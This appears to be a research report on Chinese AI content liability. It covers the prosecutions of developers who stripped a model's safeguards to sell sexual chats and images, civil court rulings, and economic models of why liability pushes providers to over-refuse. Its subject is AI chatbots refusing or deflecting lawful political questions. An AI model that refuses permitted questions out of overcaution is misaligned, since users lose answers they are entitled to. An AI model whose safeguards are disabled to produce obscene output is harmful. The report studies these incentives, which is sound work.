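The defence argued that the instructions were meant to make conversations livelier and more emotional. It also pointed out that the app was already running when China introduced the Interim Measures (Cao, 2026, *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*). Users testified that they had actively induced the obscene replies in private chats. The court accepted that the chats did not amount to public distribution but still found serious social harm. It relied on the Measures to hold the developers responsible as producers of what the model wrote. It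 also objected that they had reviewed only the characters' background stories and had not properly checked users' messages or the model's replies.

The alleged offence changed repeatedly as the case moved from the police to the appeal court, according to a Beijing News report, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026). Police opened the case as illegal use of an information network and detained one developer for producing obscene material. Prosecutors later charged the developers with distributing it, but the trial court convicted them of producing it. On 3 December 2026 the appeal court changed the conviction to both producing and distributing. It left the sentences unchanged, so the offence was much harder to predict than the punishment.

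In a second case, from Yuyao in Zhejiang province, a court sentenced six people to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that a former programmer at a large games company led the group, which disabled a model's safeguards and sold sexual chats and images. The service made more than 370,000 still images but took in only about 170,000 yuan, roughly a twentieth of Alien Chat's revenue. The defendants pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the requests, but the court replied that users acted within a framework the defendants had built, which gave the defendants substantial control over the output.

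These convictions are limited evidence of the risk to a mainstream provider. Both groups deliberately removed a model's safeguards and charged for the result, whereas a company whose ordinary chatbot occasionally writes something obscene has done neither. However, the reasoning that a provider is the author of a private reply, even one a user asked for, could also affect mainstream providers.

### When someone sues

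Civil courts treat providers more leniently. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance for judges on AI disputes. Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) explains that a provider is liable only if it was at fault, unless a statute sets a different rule. Judges consider, among other things, what the provider could foresee and what precautions it took.

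For answers that damage someone's reputation or privacy, Article 7 of the court's guidance makes a provider liable if it receives notice and fails to act in time. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the complainant's real identity. A court official defended this approach because providers can't foresee everything users will type or review every result individually (Lv, 2026, *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*). The same is true of political answers, but Article 4 of the Interim Measures makes no allowance for it.

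The rulings so far have followed the principle of fault:

- In Hangzhou, a user sued for 9,999 yuan after a chatbot gave wrong information about a university and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court dismissed the claim. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) attributes this to the provider's warnings to users and its use of common methods to improve accuracy.
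- Another Hangzhou case concerned a platform on which users had trained models to draw Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court found that the platform had contributed to copyright infringement and awarded 30,000 yuan, a tenth of the claim.
- A third company offered a tool for writing fake personal recommendations in the style of the social network Xiaohongshu. It had to pay 200,000 yuan for unfair competition, also a tenth of the claim.

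Mondaq's *AI“犯错”，谁之过？* compares these three cases and finds that the duty of care was greater when the service was more specialised and the provider had more control. The provider of a general chatbot had no general duty to review its output. But the paper also advises providers to review strictly for information that the law prohibits, so winning such a lawsuit does little to reassure a provider worried about political content.

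Not every provider has won a dispute over false statements. A court held a search platform liable for defamation after the platform put a false, AI-generated accusation against a man next to his photograph. Sometimes courts hold the user liable instead. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) covers a Beijing ruling against a person who published defamatory AI-generated videos about a dead livestreamer.

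Civil liability has become predictable enough to insure. In October 2026, according to IT之家's *AI“专属保险”* (2026), insurers launched cover for harm that AI output causes to other people and for a provider's own costs, such as repairs and refunds. The description of the cover does not mention regulators' fines. *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (程, 2026), a Beijing News commentary, praised the Supreme People's Court for matching responsibility to control and warned that indiscriminate tightening often makes the result more conservative rather than safer. Chinese state-linked media can evidently discuss over-caution, at least when writing about civil law.

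### Which violations become public

The well-known cases that name or describe a particular AI service are too few to support reliable rates, but they are unevenly distributed:

| Subject | Public cases | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Political answers | One probable case, ChatYuan | General reference to laws and policies |
| Sexual content | Three: Zhumengdao, Alien Chat and the Yuyao service | Type of output identified, with detailed reasoning in the two prosecutions |
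| Fraud, rumours and impersonation | None among these cases, though regulators have punished many users' accounts | Examples published during campaigns |
| Missing labels | None among these cases | Campaign announcements describe general improvements |

The iFlytek case does not belong in the table because no regulator is known to have imposed a sanction. Local offices may have punished other services with little publicity.

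There may be few political cases because regulators rarely punish providers for political answers, or because they do it privately to avoid drawing attention to the answers. Providers may also block so much that officials seldom find anything to punish, in which case penalties could be a strong deterrent even though they are rare. But there is no direct evidence on record that a large provider has paid a heavy fine for a political answer, and anyone who argues that fear of penalties causes over-censorship has to account for that.

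### Three kinds of uncertainty

A provider may not know what officials forbid, whether they will notice a violation, or how severely they will punish it.

Providers are unsure what is forbidden mainly when the content is political. A developer who tells a model to produce explicit sexual content can have little doubt that this is illegal. But a company deciding whether its chatbot may repeat criticism of a living leader has only loose wording to go on, and it could not have learned where the limit was from either the ChatYuan notice or the Hangzhou start-up's first test. Clearer explanations of failed tests would reduce this uncertainty even if the penalties stayed the same.

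Detection depends heavily on chance. China had 602 million users of generative AI by the end of 2025, and officials cannot read all their conversations. Users reported Alien Chat about ten months after its launch, journalists drew attention to Zhumengdao, and a parent found the essay on the iFlytek tablet. Any single bad answer probably has a tiny chance of reaching an official, but when a service gives millions of answers a day, the chance that at least one will is much larger, and the provider cannot know in advance which.

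The size of the penalty is uncertain even when the violation is clear. Fines under Article 69 range from 50,000 to 10 million yuan, and a regulator can also issue only a warning or close the service. The top level of penalty depends on the content's "impact", which may depend on how widely people share it, so an answer could become a serious violation if a screenshot of it spreads. Article 73 of the law and separate official guidance allow lighter penalties in some circumstances. This gives some protection to a provider that corrects a problem quickly, but it has much less control over how far a screenshot spreads before finding out about it.

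## Why liability can make refusing the cheaper choice

There is no public record of a large provider paying a heavy fine for a political answer. A provider can still have good reason to refuse lawful questions, because it earns very little from any one answer and could lose a great deal from a bad one. American legal scholars developed this argument for internet companies that carry other people's speech.

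### Little to gain from any one item

The law professor Michael Meyerson coined the term "collateral censorship" in 1995. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) describes how it works. The state threatens to punish a company in order to control what the company's users say. The company blocks too much because losing a few users barely affects its business, while repeated penalties for what strangers say could seriously damage it.

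A company that carries other people's words may suppress more than the speakers would, even though both fear punishment. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, attributes this to their different stakes. Someone who posts a complaint about an employer may want revenge, a reputation or the satisfaction of warning others. The website gets none of these, and losing one post hardly changes its advertising revenue. It also runs a greater risk than the author because it wasn't there and doesn't know whether the complaint is true. Wu points out that a true report of corporate wrongdoing can be among the most useful posts on a message board and also among the most dangerous for the operator to keep.

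Sorting lawful speech from unlawful speech also costs money. Kreimer argues in *Censorship by Proxy* (2006) that a company may instead block anything that could cause trouble, since dropping one website is almost always cheaper than hiring a lawyer. In his Pennsylvania example, law enforcement told internet access companies to disable 400 web addresses that allegedly contained child pornography. The companies complied in all but one instance without waiting for a court to rule. A court later found that they had also blocked about 1.2 million innocent websites. They had blocked whole groups of sites because that was easier than blocking a single page.

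*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to Chinese AI. An authoritarian government gets some benefit from tolerating criticism, because complaints reveal corrupt officials and failing policies. An AI developer gets none of that benefit but bears the risk of allowing too much. It may therefore find a broad ban cheaper than censoring as selectively as the state does, and refuse criticism that officials would have allowed. These mistakes are also hard for outsiders to detect, because only the user who asked the question sees a refusal, whereas researchers can find and count deleted posts.

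### A producer with the incentives of a carrier

The theory does not fit AI providers perfectly. Balkin sees no special problem when A and B belong to the same firm, or when A is B's publisher, because a newspaper has an interest in defending what its reporters write. Wu likewise excludes companies that are themselves the speaker. Article 9 of the Interim Measures places AI providers in that group by treating them as the producers of what their models generate.

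But the theory depends on incentives rather than legal labels. Although the provider is liable as an author, its incentives are much closer to a carrier's. A newspaper has reason to risk publishing an investigation because dropping it would mean losing months of work and perhaps a prize. When a chatbot declines to discuss presidential term limits, the company loses only one reply out of millions, which no employee wrote and none will defend. The company also knows less than an author would about whether the reply is accurate, because nobody there checked the facts before the model produced it.

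Wu makes another exception for liability that lawmakers designed for intermediaries, since they could take the intermediary's position into account when they set it. This exception is about when American courts should grant companies immunity, and it does not imply that a company will respond mildly to a rule written for it. One could still argue that any caution the Interim Measures cause is intended, since they are designed for AI providers.

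### The decision rule

Suppose a provider has to answer a question or refuse it. Three quantities matter:

- p, the chance that officials object to the answer (which requires them to see it)
- L, the provider's loss if they do
- B, the provider's gain from an acceptable answer

If refusing costs nothing and earns nothing, answering is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average. The provider does better to refuse when pL > (1 − p)B, which is the same as

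p > B / (B + L).

If L equals B, the provider refuses only when officials are more likely than not to object. If L is 99 times B, it refuses whenever the chance of an objection is above 1%.

As an invented example, let B be 1 and suppose users ask 10,000 questions. The chance that officials object to an answer is 0.5% for 9,000 of the questions, 3% for 900, and 60% for the remaining 100. If the provider answered them all, officials would object to about 132 answers.

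| Loss (L) | Provider refuses if p is above | Questions refused | Acceptable answers lost | Objectionable answers still given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | About 40 | About 72 |
| 99 | 1% | 1,000 | About 913 | About 45 |
| 1,980 | About 0.05% | 10,000 | About 9,868 | None |

Each increase in the penalty L prevents some objectionable answers, but sacrifices more acceptable ones for each one prevented. Raising L from 1 to 99 prevents 27 objectionable answers and sacrifices 873 acceptable ones, or about 32 for each. Raising it further to 1,980 prevents another 45 and sacrifices another 8,955, or 199 for each. The provider has no reason to refuse less, because users bear most of the loss when acceptable answers are refused.

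"Acceptable" here means acceptable to officials. They may object to some answers that are lawful under the written rules, in which case the table understates over-censorship.

Real stakes are far more lopsided than these. If an answer earned a provider 0.01 yuan (another invented figure), the smallest fine under Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law would justify refusing any question with more than a one-in-five-million chance of causing it. For the largest fine, the threshold would be one in a billion. But officials are also very unlikely to see any particular answer, so we can't tell from the size of the fines whether an ordinary political question exceeds the threshold.

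A provider can also deflect by reciting the official position. If this carries no risk and keeps 0.3 of the gain, because some users are satisfied with it, deflecting is always better than refusing. With L at 99, it is also better than a full answer once p is above 0.7%. A provider that can deflect will therefore do so on some questions it would otherwise have answered.

### What uncertainty adds

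Uncertainty about the size of the penalty need not change a provider's decision. Suppose that an objection costs the provider nothing nine times out of ten and 990 the tenth time. The average loss is still 99, so a company that cares only about averages still refuses at 1%. Uncertainty about how often officials inspect works in much the same way. Columbia Law School's *Companies Dislike Uncertainty, Now We Know Why* lists variation in inspection rates and enforcement budgets as examples of uncertainty that does not affect compliance.

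A wide spread of possible outcomes matters to a risk-averse company, which would pay to avoid a gamble. Kreimer compares dropping a risky customer to buying insurance. A company may drop the customer even when the expected loss is no greater than the expected gain.

The spread of possible losses also matters if the worst outcome would close the company. A loss of 99 might leave it in business, while a loss of 990 would bankrupt it and destroy its future profits. The average total loss is then greater than 99, even though the average fine is not. The effect can be the opposite for a start-up with little money and poor prospects. It cannot lose more than it has, so a huge penalty may deter it no more than a moderate one.

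Doubt about what officials forbid raises p for harmless content. If the provider in the example knew exactly which 132 answers officials would object to, it would refuse those and answer the rest. Even a severe penalty therefore causes no over-refusal when the rule is perfectly clear.

Now suppose officials issue a vague new ban on harming the nation's image. The provider can't tell what the ban covers, so it raises its estimate of p for the 9,000 ordinary questions from 0.5% to 2%. With L at 99, it now refuses all 10,000 questions, as it would have if the penalty had risen twentyfold, even if officials object to the same things as before. With L at 1, the higher estimate doesn't change which questions it refuses. In this model, large-scale over-refusal requires both a large loss and unclear rules.

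### When unclear rules have the opposite effect

Besides making a series of yes-or-no choices, a provider in practice chooses how strict to be overall. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) analyse this kind of choice for a company that must act before it knows where a court will draw the line between legal and illegal behaviour. They find that this uncertainty can make even a risk-neutral company too cautious or not cautious enough.

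Let x be the amount of risk the company takes, and x* the amount that is best for society as a whole. F(x) is the chance that the company will be liable, and H(x) is the penalty, which equals the harm that its behaviour is expected to cause. F′ and H′ are the amounts by which these grow when the company takes slightly more risk. It will be too cautious if

F′(x*) · H(x*) > [1 − F(x*)] · H′(x*).

The left side is what the company saves because taking slightly less risk makes it less likely to pay any penalty. The right side is the part of the extra harm that it expects never to pay for.

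For example, suppose that at x* the company has a 50% chance of being liable for a penalty of 100, and that one more step of risk would raise the chance to 51% and the penalty to 101. Stepping back saves the company about 1 by lowering its chance of liability (one percentage point of 100). If it takes the extra risk instead, it expects to escape liability for only half of the extra harm, or 0.5, so it becomes too cautious. But if the authorities catch only one violation in ten, the chance of liability falls to 5% and each step changes it by only a tenth of a percentage point. Stepping back then saves the company 0.1, while taking the extra risk lets it expect to escape liability for 0.95 of the extra harm, so it takes too much risk.

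Three features of a legal system push companies towards excessive caution in this model:

- A slight violation brings a heavy penalty. If the penalty instead starts at zero and rises with the extra harm, uncertainty only ever makes companies too lax.
- A little more caution greatly reduces the chance of liability.
- The penalty depends little on how bad the violation was.

Liability can make companies too cautious even when courts are unbiased. Calfee and Craswell give a plausible case in which this is likely even though the court is as likely to be too lenient as too strict.

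Chinese law can encourage both laxity and caution. Officials rarely see a given answer and can respond to a minor failure with a warning, which encourages laxity. But the penalty for a visible failure may depend on how far a screenshot spreads, which has little to do with how wrong the answer was. Under the model, the incentive for caution is clearest in the test before launch. Officials ask the questions themselves, so they are unlikely to miss a bad answer, and a company that fails narrowly may wait months, just like one that fails badly.

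Later work gives another reason not to assume that vague rules make companies over-comply. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, by Baker and Raskolnikov, studies regulators who concentrate on flagrant violations. A company then gains nothing from doing much more than the rules require, but loses heavily if it turns out to have broken them badly. Greater uncertainty therefore lowers the company's profits, but may make it comply only slightly more or slightly less. This explains why large companies lobby for clear rules and will even accept less favourable ones in exchange for clarity. It also means that a provider's complaints about vague rules are not evidence that it over-censors.

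Raskolnikov's *Probabilistic Compliance* is even less favourable to the over-censorship argument. It concludes that companies tend to take more compliant positions when the law is clearer, so vague rules would usually make them less cautious.

### Vagueness as a method of control

Political scientists and China scholars have studied the same question in people rather than companies. The best-known account is *The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, a 2002 essay by the sinologist Perry Link, republished by ChinaFile. Link compares Chinese censorship to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier. The snake seldom moves, but the people beneath it adjust their behaviour without being told how.

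The Soviet Union, by contrast, published handbooks of forbidden phrases and employed a large bureaucracy to enforce them. China's AI standard is closer to Link's description because it leaves providers to choose most of their keywords.

Link considers the vagueness deliberate and lists four advantages for the state. A vague accusation frightens more people, since any of them might be guilty of it, and it makes each of them cautious about more things. It leads suspects under interrogation to reveal what the police did not know. It also lets leaders punish whomever they like while appearing to follow the law. In the decision rule, a vague accusation raises p for harmless behaviour. Link's example is a young professor who cancelled a research trip to China in 2001, after the arrests of two sociologists. She studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907, and did not think her subject would cause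 trouble, but she had no idea what would.

Such caution can spread even when punishment is rare. In *Amplifying Silence* (2012), Stern and Hassid report that coercion such as imprisonment and administrative punishment affects far fewer than 1% of Chinese journalists and lawyers. To explain why most of the others comply, they point to "control parables", cautionary stories about someone who went too far, often told by colleagues rather than officials. These stories teach people what to avoid by explaining why someone was punished, but the explanation may be a guess.

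The usual account of ChatYuan's suspension could be a parable of this kind for AI developers. Officials never confirmed the cause, but anyone who believes it was the chatbot's answer about Ukraine might conclude that chatbots should not discuss the war. The Hangzhou start-up that asked other companies how to pass its test would probably have listened to such stories.

These studies apply only partly to companies. A journalist risks going to prison or losing their career, while a large provider has lawyers and regular contact with its regulator. The companies that helped draft the national standard probably have a better idea of what officials want than the Tang historian did.

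It is also unclear whether officials intend the vagueness. Link infers its purpose mainly from its usefulness to the state, and he told a Taipei audience in 2024 that the snake image came from his own unease when talking to officials (Taipei Times, 2024). Stern and O'Brien's *Politics at the Boundary* offers a different explanation, based on how lawyers, journalists and leaders of non-governmental organisations see the state. It describes some well-patrolled forbidden zones, beyond which different parts of the state send mixed signals. A provider that has to satisfy both the CAC and the police may also receive mixed signals that nobody planned.

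Vague rules can also have purposes other than creating fear. Ang finds in *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication* that Party and government leaders use ambiguous directives to encourage flexibility and experimentation, and clear ones to endorse or forbid something. She studied instructions to the bureaucracy, but the officials who called their approach to generative AI tolerant and prudent may have had similar aims.

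A provider's calculation depends only on p, L and B, so it is the same whether the vagueness is deliberate or accidental. The intent does affect how officials will react to over-refusal. A chatbot that avoids all politics is a success if they want companies to be afraid, but otherwise they have reason to object. The standard's duty to answer suggests that at least some officials don't want blanket refusal.

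### When the prediction fails

The decision rule leaves out any loss from refusing. If the provider loses R by refusing, for instance because users leave or the model fails the standard's test of questions it should answer, the threshold rises to (B + R)/(B + L). In the example with L at 99, the provider would answer the 900 questions with a 3% risk if R were above 2. Kreimer accepts that customers may leave if a company blocks too much, but thinks they are unlikely to do so when they cannot see what it has blocked.

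A provider may also gain more from one answer than the theory assumes. Wu notes that an auction site loses money on each listing it removes. A company that sold political research to banks would similarly lose money by refusing sensitive questions, because the answers would be its product.

Another assumption is that every objectionable answer brings its own penalty. Suppose instead that officials impose a single penalty of 99 for the whole batch of 10,000 questions, however many bad answers they find. Even if the provider refuses the riskiest 1,000 questions, officials will almost certainly object to something among the other 9,000. The provider then does best to answer everything, earn about 9,868 and pay the 99. If the single penalty exceeds those earnings, as the closure of a valuable service could, it does best to refuse everything. Actual enforcement lies somewhere between one penalty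 per answer and one per campaign, and a provider's best policy depends heavily on where in that range it falls.

Liability also gives providers less reason to over-censor where regulators judge effort rather than results. If officials excuse an occasional bad answer from a provider with reasonable safeguards, the provider gains little by refusing one more doubtful question. Chinese civil courts already take roughly this approach, and officials may do the same in practice for political content, although the Interim Measures don't require it.

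Finally, a provider may refuse lawful questions even when it is certain about the risk. If officials have privately told it to avoid discussing presidential term limits, it knows that p is high for that subject and refuses. It may obey because it fears punishment, and it still withholds more than the written rules require, but clearer published rules would not change its decision.

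## What social media moderation shows about over-removal

Chinese social media companies were liable for content long before AI providers were, so they can be used to test the prediction that liability makes companies remove too much. Researchers have posted their own texts and watched which ones disappeared, extracted keyword lists from apps, and studied records that a moderator copied from Weibo. They found a lot of over-removal, but also a large platform that ignored some government orders, which the simplest version of the theory doesn't predict.

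### The same texts on fifteen blog hosts

In 2008 a team at the University of Hong Kong tested whether Chinese blog hosts deleted the same content. The team posted 108 passages about news and public affairs on 15 hosts, including Baidu, Sina, Sohu and the Chinese services of Yahoo and Microsoft. Some passages came from the state news agency Xinhua and others from dissident websites. The team's leader, MacKinnon (2008), reports in *Studying Chinese blog censorship* that the strictest host deleted more than half of the passages and the most lenient deleted one.

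No passage disappeared from all 15 hosts. Radio Free Asia's *How China Censors Blogs* reports that, among the most sensitive passages, 13 hosts removed an item about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, and 12 removed one about Tibetan independence. Only nine removed an excerpt from an open letter by the Dalai Lama, and nine removed an item about a website for mothers who lost children in the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The hosts were more lenient with news that domestic media had already reported, and most lenient with satire.

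All of these companies operated under the same national rules, so the rules alone can't explain such large differences. Either the strict hosts deleted too much, or the lenient ones deleted too little, or both. Some lenient hosts stayed in business, which suggests the strict ones could have survived while deleting less, though the lenient ones may just have been lucky. MacKinnon replaced the companies' names with letters in the published chart because she expected the authorities to go after those that censored least.

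The idea for the test came from a Beijing lawyer who kept blogs on about a dozen services because each seemed to have different criteria. He had sued Sohu for deleting posts in which he analysed criminal cases, arguing that they broke no law, but the lawsuit made little progress. In November 2008 Sohu took down his entire blog, then restored it after he phoned an editor, who wouldn't explain the removal. An editor probably couldn't have reversed an official order so easily, so the removal looks like Sohu's own mistake, and a less famous blogger might not have had an editor to call to get it corrected.

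### An experiment on a hundred sites

The best evidence on what Chinese platforms remove comes from a 2013 experiment. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, opened two accounts on each of 100 social media sites and submitted 1,200 posts written by hand. Half the posts were about ordinary policy news, such as a proposed tax on rents. Most of the others were about four events with collective-action potential, meaning they could help people organise. One was a village protest over farmland that officials had taken for a golf course. For every event, some posts supported the government and others criticised it, and the team assigned posts to accounts at random. The team then checked from computers around the world which posts appeared and which stayed up.

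Writing about one of the four events raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Posts that supported the government, such as by praising how the authorities handled a protest, were about as likely to be censored as posts that criticised it.

Platforms that delete such praise remove more than the written rules require, since no published rule bans support for the police. But they may be following officials' wishes rather than acting out of caution, because if officials want a protest forgotten, they want the praise gone too. A moderator at a large search company described this policy in an October 2024 interview with the Chinese-language outlet Mang Mang, which ChinaFile published in English. The moderator said that around the anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown, the company removed even comments that praised the army for restoring order, because the aim was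 to make the public forget the event.

The experiment's results on automated review are better evidence of over-caution. On 66 of the 100 sites, software held at least some posts for inspection before publication. It held 40% of all posts the team submitted, and 63% of those never appeared. About a quarter of all submissions (0.40 × 0.63) were therefore held and never published.

The software selected posts badly. Its keywords seem to have included "China", "law", "government" and "masses", which occur in every kind of political writing. It held posts about the four protest events only slightly more often than other posts. If anything, it held more posts that supported the government than posts that opposed it. Nine of twelve comparisons showed this pattern, though only two were statistically clear. This is partly because people who praised a new anti-corruption policy used the word "corruption"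 more often than people who criticised it, so the software held more of the praise.

The automated stage had almost no effect on how much more often posts about protests disappeared than posts about other subjects, so King and colleagues conclude that human censors corrected the software's errors. That holds for the comparison between subjects, but it doesn't mean that harmless posts got through. If the software held posts about protests and posts about other subjects equally often, at least 26% of the held posts about other subjects never appeared, even if none of the held protest posts did ((0.63 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 26%). The real minimum is somewhat lower, because the software held protest posts slightly more often.

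The team also measured deletions from real discussions that had nothing to do with protests:

| Subject of the discussion | Share of published posts deleted |
|---|---|
| Xi Jinping's visit to a steamed-bun shop, critical posts | 18% |
| The same visit, supportive posts | 14% |
| The same visit, posts that only described it | 21% |
| A woman who married a man with a view of the Potala Palace in Tibet | 12% |
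| A joke about the 54-character name of an office in Xinjiang | 10% |
| Artists and their cats, including those of the dissident Ai Weiwei | 6% |

The differences between the three kinds of post about Xi are within the margin of error. Moderators deleted about a fifth of the posts that merely reported that the president had bought lunch, even though such a post could hardly break the law. They may have deleted some of these posts for ordinary reasons, such as advertising or bad language, but those reasons are unlikely to explain why they deleted posts about Xi's lunch more than three times as often as posts about cats.

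### Who reviews most

The government ran 20 of the 100 sites, state-owned enterprises ran 25, and private firms ran 55. Government sites held the largest share of posts for review and private sites the smallest. King and colleagues attribute this to the penalties. A government employee who lets a dangerous post through could lose their job at once, whereas officials usually cannot fire a private company's employee. They can close the company's site, but more often they pressure its managers. Private sites also need to publish as much as they can to attract users.

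This comparison comes about as close as any Chinese evidence to showing that liability itself causes over-removal, because all the sites were under the same national rules. Sites held back more posts where staff had more to lose and less to gain from a post. But ownership was not randomly assigned, private sites tended to have the most users, and the explanation about jobs comes from interviews. The comparison also can't separate fear of punishment from a lack of interest in attracting readers.

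To learn how sites choose what to block, the researchers set up their own site, with no outside users, and bought standard forum software. Automated review was off by default. The software let them hold posts by keyword, user or time of day, and delete them in bulk by date or length. The supplier's support staff gladly advised them on how to satisfy the government, and suggested hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The researchers also found in interviews that sites were very unsure what the government required, especially smaller sites with few official connections. These smaller sites may have had no clearer guidance than a supplier's advice.

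### Is there a central list?

Over-removal on Chinese social media seems to come partly from companies' own decisions about what to block. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, extracted the keyword lists built into a group of Chinese live-video apps and found 17,547 different keywords. The companies' lists had little in common with each other or with older lists from chat programs. The companies had apparently received general instructions, rather than a shared government list of forbidden words, and worked out the details themselves.

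These longer lists could still contain a short list set centrally. Officials send specific orders about particular events, which would put the same few terms on every company's list. Shared terms can also come from a commercial supplier, like the one in the 2013 experiment that offered its customers a ready-made list of keywords.

Batke and Edelson suggest in *II. Service-Level Censorship* that officials don't issue a complete list of banned content because a company could defend itself by saying that anything missing from the list was allowed. Some subjects are also too sensitive to list publicly, since listing the Tiananmen massacre would remind people of it. Without a complete list, a company unsure where the limit lies may remove whatever seems close to it.

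Citizen Lab found that during the Communist Party's 2017 congress, WeChat, China's largest messaging app, blocked neutral and even potentially favourable references to government policies and Party ideology, as well as criticism of leaders. Officials influence such decisions through directives, but the company chooses which words to block, so it is hard to tell whether the officials or the company went too far.

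Officials check whether companies remove enough content. Batke and Edelson found in government purchasing records that in 2020 the CAC hired a research institute to build a system that would automatically post banned material on commercial platforms and record how they responded. A platform that deletes lawful posts would do no worse on this test.

### How orders reached the moderators

Much of what outsiders know about moderation inside a Chinese company comes from Liu Lipeng, who worked in Weibo's censorship office in Tianjin from 2011 to 2013 and secretly copied the instructions that each shift left for the next. Radio Free Asia's *Former Chinese Censor Calls on Social Media Users to Stand Up* identifies him as the person who later gave work logs to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press-freedom organisation in New York, so CPJ's 2016 articles and several later profiles rest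 largely on the same witness. Weibo's parent company, Sina, declined to verify the documents. But other former Weibo censors quoted in Taipei Times (2013) described a similar basic routine, in which software marked a small fraction of posts as sensitive and people then decided whether to delete them.

Sina's government relations specialist received orders from officials on messaging apps and passed them to the censorship managers. Many agencies could send orders. Even the Ministry of Agriculture could have posts removed, according to the former employee in CPJ's *The business of censorship* (2016). Some orders were clear and urgent, and named the accounts or posts to remove. Others were very vague, and came from meetings where the specialist studied the "spirit" of some larger meeting.

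Even an order that named an exact phrase could leave a platform to guess what else to delete. In February 2011, after anonymous posts called for a "Jasmine Revolution" modelled on the uprising in Tunisia, officials told websites to delete the phrase "a nice bunch of jasmine" and "related information". Social media sites then blocked the words "jasmine", "Egypt" and "Tunisia", according to the journalist Yi-Ling Liu's *A Day in the Life of an Internet Censor* (2026). Videos of Hu Jintao, then China's president, singing a folk song about jasmine also disappeared. Officials may have demanded some of these removals in other orders, but a company that received only the first one would have had to decide for itself whether "related information" included mentions of Egypt.

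Companies were also slow to lift restrictions. Organisers of the 2011 protests had used "McDonald's" and "combo No. 3" as code words, so Weibo added both to its list of sensitive terms and kept them there until the end of 2012. In CPJ's *Read and delete* (2016), the former employee attributes this to "both tardiness and playing it safe". The list grew from 2,000 terms to more than 10,000 during his time at the company. He thought this made moderation worse because the staff had too many harmless posts to read. Weibo's software flagged "freedom" and "democracy" for careful examination, although both are on the official list of core socialist values.

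Later accounts from other companies describe similar habits. In the interview that ChinaFile published in English, the search company's moderator said that managers gave only vague examples of what to remove and never explained them. His superiors once made him delete a post asking why Chiang Kai-shek had not assassinated Mao Zedong in Chongqing, although he argued that it was perfectly normal. He eventually guessed that they had objected to the suggestion that anyone might kill a great man, and he presumably applied that guess to later posts.

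The clearest case of collateral censorship comes from ByteDance, the owner of the video app Douyin. A former employee described it to Shen in *I helped build ByteDance's censorship machine*. Moderators could not understand livestreams in Uyghur or in some other languages and dialects. They warned these streamers to switch to Mandarin and cut off those who didn't, whatever they were talking about. Moderators repeatedly asked engineers for software that would detect Uyghur and end the stream automatically, so that they would no longer be responsible for what they missed. The engineers decided against it because they had too little Uyghur speech to train it on and the company already watched the most popular streams closely.

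The written rules don't ban a cooking lesson in Uyghur, but ByteDance lost very little by cutting the stream off. Checking it would have required a moderator who spoke Uyghur, and missing a call for separatism could have brought severe punishment. The episode fits the theory of collateral censorship almost exactly, though it rests on one anonymous employee's account. The same employee said that the CAC sometimes sent more than 100 directives a day, but these didn't help moderators understand what a streamer was saying.

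### When Weibo deleted less than officials wanted

The same leaked records contain the best evidence against a simple theory of over-removal. In January 2013, journalists at Southern Weekly, a newspaper in Guangdong, discovered that someone had rewritten their new year editorial to praise the Communist Party. They protested on Weibo, and thousands of people supported them. Weibo's managers told the censors to remove attacks on the provincial propaganda chief and calls for his resignation, but to leave ordinary mentions and "ordinary negative posts" alone. On 4 January, the managers told staff not to be stricter than Tencent's competing microblog. A few days after the first instructions, the censors were to hide extreme posts, stop others from spreading, and "not overkill".

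Managers often picked the mildest measure that would work, such as preventing people from sharing a post instead of hiding it, or suspending an account instead of closing it. Made in China Journal's *Me and My Censor* quotes a May 2013 instruction telling staff not to "casually handle" anything unrelated to politics or pornography. The managers were evidently worried that staff would delete too much.

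Platforms also disobeyed some orders. Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, analysed leaked Sina Weibo documents and found that the company disobeyed 16% of the government's directives, mainly because it was concerned about censoring more strictly than Tencent. Miller treats this as a principal–agent problem, which arises when someone delegates a task to an agent with different interests. Here, the government wanted content suppressed, but Sina also wanted users. The number of agencies giving orders made the problem worse.

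These documents may overlap with the logs that Liu Lipeng copied, in which case Miller's work is not wholly independent of CPJ's. Miller's work also covers only one company, during a few years when it had a strong competitor. Even so, the finding is strong evidence against the view that fear of the regulator outweighs every other consideration. Sina disobeyed about one order in six even though it knew the authorities could shut it down. CPJ points out that in 2009, after users posted about riots in Xinjiang, the authorities closed Fanfou, China's first microblogging service, for 16 months.

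But the 16% figure measures disobedience to private orders, not to the written rules. After a train crash near Wenzhou killed 40 people in July 2011, Weibo received directives to publish more heartwarming stories and not to investigate the causes. No published law banned discussion of a faulty railway signal. A platform that ignored such an order might have left lawful posts online and could still have deleted more than the law required on other topics.

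Competition also gave Weibo reasons both to censor and to hold back. It kept users by being no stricter than Tencent, but it had first become the largest microblog partly because it followed the rules better than its rivals. During the 2009 riots, it carried only information from official media, while the authorities shut down competitors that censored too slowly. A platform therefore did best by censoring just enough to stay open, and no more than its remaining competitors did.

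### Too much and too little at once

A company can delete many lawful posts and still miss many forbidden ones. Suppose users write 10,000 posts, 100 of which officials would want removed. A keyword filter catches 60 of those 100 and 5% of the other 9,900, so it misses 40 posts that officials want removed and blocks 495 that they would allow. Adding more keywords would probably block many more acceptable posts while only slowly reducing the number of forbidden posts missed.

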